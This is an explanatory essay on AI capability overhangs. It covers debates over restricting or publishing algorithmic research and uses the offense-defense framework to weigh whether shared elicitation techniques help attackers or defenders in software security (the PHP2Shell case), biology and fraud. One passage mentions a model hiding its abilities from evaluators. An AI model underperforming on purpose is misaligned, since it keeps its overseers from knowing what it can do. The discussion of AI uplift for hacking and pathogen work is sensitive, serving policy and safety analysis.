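The overhang is probably larger where companies have put in less effort. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, and Claude made many mistakes. Anthropic thought better prompts and easier-to-use tools could have prevented many of them. The company has worked much harder on programming, which earns it a lot of money. The commenter who saw no growing overhang still thought it plausible that a decent amount of effort could make models much more helpful to someone developing biological weapons. If so, open-weight models are more dangerous than they appear in ordinary tests.

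Evaluators may also find it harder to measure the overhang as models improve. Another commenter expected elicitation methods to work less well on more advanced systems, whether because a model hides its abilities or for a more ordinary reason. A rough upper limit is useful for planning, but it can't rule out a kind of ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Restricting algorithmic research

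Some people want to stop the search for better techniques. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it should be illegal to publish research on more efficient and powerful AI methods. They also wanted strict international limits on the chips anyone could use. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal and that only an aggressive policy response can prevent it.

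They argue for covering research as well as chips because a limit on compute becomes weaker as methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. At that rate, a legal limit that keeps developers 60 times below a dangerous level would stop working after a year. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights, but even if the true rate were tenfold a year, the limit would last only about 21 months.

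A ban only on training would leave the overhang in place and give people more time to find it. With no new models to build, researchers would have every reason to get more out of the old ones. The 2025 essay on overhangs similarly suggests that people may notice the effect only after a pause. It expresses the hope that governments could by then withdraw models if necessary, but they could not withdraw open-weight models.

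Research that needs large data centres would be easier to restrict, because governments can inspect them. A ban on publishing would slow the spread of complex training methods, but it would do much less about prompts and simple scaffolds, which people can develop on a laptop. Unless it exempted safety testing, a ban would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what existing models can do, so in Christiano's terms the extra time would come with less understanding of the danger.

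### Disclosing everything but the weights

Kokotajlo and five co-authors want to slow AI down too, but they would make research public. Their 2026 proposal, AI 2040: Plan A, calls for a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". He told 80,000 Hours that customers' conversations would also stay private.

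Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would train models and run experiments only in monitored research data centres. One database would hold the weights and some other sensitive material, and no human could look at it directly. A second would hold nearly everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request material from this second database, and each release would become public. Members of the public could also buy compute in the data centre and experiment on models still in training.

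All outgoing data would share a connection of about one megabyte per second, which would make weights harder to steal. A terabyte would take about 12 days to send, and everyone could inspect the channel.

This would remove two of a leading company's current advantages in elicitation. Its rivals could read its scaffolds and training methods, and outsiders could try their own techniques on its newest models before release. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would get them at once. The agreement would limit the pace of progress directly, so publication would not automatically speed up the whole field, as it might today.

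The main cost is that secret projects outside the agreement could use the published research. The plan compares total transparency with two more restrictive options and gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
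| Filtered transparency | edited reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | almost nothing, with staff confined to the site | 14% |

If those guesses are right, total transparency leaks only 20 percentage points more than the filtered version, because researchers who leave remember what they learned. Kokotajlo and his colleagues favour openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone who thinks a small secret project could become dangerous with a few good ideas would choose differently. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also admit that companies might avoid research that could make their own models look bad if they could not hide the results.

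The METR employee's post gives a practical reason to want full disclosure. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant. It could ask companies about dangers it already suspected, but it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. An evaluator limited to such questions can miss a new elicitation technique because it doesn't know to ask about it.

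The same employee doubts that total transparency will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, with more evaluators working inside the companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

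## When everyone's capability rises at once, do attackers or defenders gain more?

A technique that makes every model more capable also helps the people who secure software and develop vaccines. Pessimists therefore have to show that attackers' ability to do harm grows faster than defenders' ability to prevent it. Bostrom assumes such an imbalance when he worries about weapons that are much easier to use than to stop, but not every kind of attack has one.

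### When publishing helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research causes more misuse than it prevents. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually announce a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe found those arguments reasonable for software but doubted that they applied to AI.

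In their framework, a publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply an idea but not enough to discover it.

The same considerations apply to defenders, but their benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a fix, whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and each building had to make that change separately. Nuclear research favours attackers even more, because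 a centrifuge design doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this defence and wanted researchers to ask what practice they would like the whole field to follow. A lab should therefore consider how soon likely attackers would find a technique anyway, and should not treat a competitor's plan to publish as a good reason to go first.

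They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, which might still outweigh the harm.

### Why a technique is different from a flaw or a model

A new model helps only the people who switch to it, but a new elicitation technique can improve the models people already use. Using a published prompt also takes almost no skill. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that some ready-made attack programs extend the Goldilocks zone to amateurs, and a prompt or a finished scaffold can do the same. A paper that describes a scaffold without the code helps fewer people at first, although others often later write easier-to-use versions. But simple prompts are easy to rediscover, so publishing them changes less than their ease of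 use suggests.

Attackers also need a model that will do what they ask. Companies can watch for misuse on their own servers, which gives criminals a reason to prefer open-weight models. Those models trail the best closed ones by several months. Defenders can work openly with the strongest models, and sometimes with models nobody else can use, such as Claude Mythos Preview. A technique that everyone learns at the same time may therefore help defenders more for a while.

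No patch can block a general technique for finding software flaws, so defenders benefit only if they use the technique to find their own weaknesses and then fix them one by one. Whether that works depends more on what they are defending than on the technique.

### Software: early access and slow patches

Software makers can scan their code before release and remove flaws before attackers can use them. Once software is in use, a patch protects only those who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was.

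Suppose that after a patch is released, the share of servers without it halves every h months, and attackers need a months to build a working attack. The average time a server stays open to attack is then (h / ln 2) × 2^(−a/h) months.

| Unpatched share halves every | Exposure if the attack is ready at once | Exposure if it takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 6.9 months |

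A technique that saves attackers those two months adds about one month of exposure where patches spread quickly and nearly two where they spread slowly. Spreading patches faster has a much larger effect. If the unpatched share halved every month instead of every six months, exposure would fall by more than six months whether attackers were quick or slow. These figures are only illustrative, and they ignore attacks that begin before a patch exists.

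### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces the story of two critical flaws in PHP to 2024, when researchers found several bugs that nobody could exploit, and so the bugs went unfixed. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found the first of the two flaws with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the OpenAI model.

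Calif said it had used only generally available models and no special tools, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article named after the two flaws' nickname. Calif considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the model. So the experts got more out of public models because they knew where to look, not because they had a new technique that anyone could copy.

The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, arranged for the largest web hosts to get patches before the public did. But Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers were already trying to use the flaws on 17 October. Whittaker thought they had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Many websites went offline in the two days before PHP published the emergency patches on 21 October, and the British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised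 organisations to disconnect their systems.

By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, which he had deliberately set up to make the attack easier. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread exploitation that day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same evening. But Greig (2026) pointed out in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation. By then, two security companies had reported successful attacks and withdrawn the claims.

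Reports of real break-ins came later in the week. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack from three days earlier. The security company Dream had found that a suspected China-linked attacker picked 240 targets and took full control of 25, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker had combined the PHP flaws with a separate flaw in Linux. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, also wrote that another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks.

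Dream found Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so its presence does not establish that Claude took part. The finding suggests that attackers use the same public scaffolds and open-weight models as everyone else.

On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. By early December, the discussion had turned to whether the industry had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) asked readers in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

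Shevlane and Dafoe's framework explains much of this. A good fix existed, and the biggest hosts had it early. Dream thought the China-linked group had developed its own version of the attack, in which case the most capable attackers did not need help. Most of the others could send thousands of requests but had no reliable attack. The security firm Trail of Bits had built one that, according to its chief executive, worked on standard configurations, but it had not released it. Releasing it might have let many of the people already probing servers get in.

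The patches did not reach everyone. The firewalls that the China-linked attacker took over ran a version of PHP too old for the emergency release, so their owners depended on the manufacturer for a fix. Whittaker also thought the world had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The case is good evidence that defenders who move first can prevent a mass attack, but weaker evidence about how much damage the flaws caused, because companies don't always notice or report break-ins.

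### How fast hacking ability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the longest hacking tasks, by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was about 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's tests on software tasks implied a similar 4.2 months.

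Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI had no task longer than 12 hours, so it could no longer measure the model's limit. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed the simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

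AISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend mostly reflects improvements in models rather than in techniques. On its simulated networks, where the limit was 100 million tokens, AISI expected that a higher limit would improve results, especially for recent models. Newer models may therefore have more hidden capability that a good technique could bring out, as the pessimists fear.

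The measurements do not include defence. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the networks. Defenders also benefit from the same skills, as they did with Mythos Preview.

Maintainers still have to fix the flaws that models find. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. If a new technique doubles the number of flaws that both sides can find, but maintainers can't fix them any faster, attackers gain more. A technique that also made models better at writing and testing patches would help, but organisations would still have to install the patches.

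### Biology and fraud: when there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with research on dangerous viruses, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. After decades of work, there is still no vaccine against HIV. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took most of a year to win approval, and producing and distributing them took longer. AI may speed up vaccine design much more than the trials and manufacturing that follow, and an attacker does not have to wait for approval.

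Less is known about how much elicitation techniques add to the danger. UK AISI tested models released up to October 2025 on designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA widely used in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models could find the right sequences in online databases, even when the instructions did not name them. UK AISI thought AI help might cut the design work from weeks to days. It attributed this mostly to tools and to the models' ability to search and combine information on their own. The models still struggled to complete a whole design because they made mistakes such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

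In another of its studies, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for work with viruses. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (likely range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean 54% of the model group did. Writing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. The comparison also measures the effect of having a model at all, so it doesn't isolate what a better scaffold would add.

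There is fairly good evidence that tools help with parts of biological work, but it does not include an estimate like the compute-equivalent gains for programming or mathematics. A new scaffold might help less in biology because so much depends on skilled laboratory work, which software cannot do for an untrained person. Even a little help could matter, though, because one successful biological attack might harm far more people than a break-in at a company.

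Fraud also lacks a simple patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to interfere mostly with social life, because it can imitate people. In 2019, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone to get a company to send them money. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Automatic detection may not help enough. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study it, and used a detector to remove its most recognisable articles. The detector then had more trouble with the rest, unless it was trained on many new examples. Detecting fake voices could also require companies to monitor ordinary calls. A scaffold that let a model run thousands of conversations at once would make these problems worse, and banks and telephone companies could not undo it with an update.

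### Can resilience make up the difference?

Optimists can answer that society can be safe without blocking every attack. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects more than the technology will. They want institutions to reform in the meantime.

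Resilience helps even against jumps in capability that nobody predicted. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is safer from any hacking technique, including ones not yet invented. Better ventilation and disease surveillance help against many pathogens, natural or engineered.

Pessimists reply that such measures take time, and a jump may not leave enough. In the earlier threshold example, a published technique brought the leader's arrival at the dangerous level forward from 20 months to 6. If work on defences starts today, that jump matters only for those that take between 6 and 20 months. A defence that takes a year, for example, will be ready in time only if there is no jump. One that takes two months will be ready either way, while one that takes three years will be late even without the jump and would have needed an earlier start.

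Both sides therefore have a reason to begin now, but it's still unclear how much danger a jump would bring. Kapoor and his co-authors are probably right that organisations will take years to make full use of AI. That delay also slows defence, because hospitals, banks and governments are large organisations, while a small group of criminals can adopt a new scaffold in an afternoon. But attackers have bottlenecks too. Thousands of attempts on PHP servers led to few known break-ins, and a would-be bioterrorist would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

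### Who gains in each domain

Defenders probably gain more from a shared technique if they get to use it first and it applies to widely used software whose maintainers can deliver updates quickly. A lab with a much better scaffold for finding flaws could let those maintainers use it for a few months before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that researchers can release an idea, the code and an easy-to-use tool separately, and can share some of these only with people they trust. A delay helps much less with old devices that rarely get updates, and attackers are likely to gain more there no matter when the technique comes out.

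Attackers probably gain more in fraud too. But a single fraud usually harms few people, so banks and their customers can learn from early cases before losses become very large.

In biology, a technique that substantially helped people make a pathogen would help attackers far more than defenders. Giving defenders access a few months early would achieve little, since no one could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time, so it would be sensible to withhold the technique. If such a technique exists, the pessimists' case is strongest in biology. So far, the evidence for large gains from elicitation techniques comes mainly from programming, hacking and mathematics.
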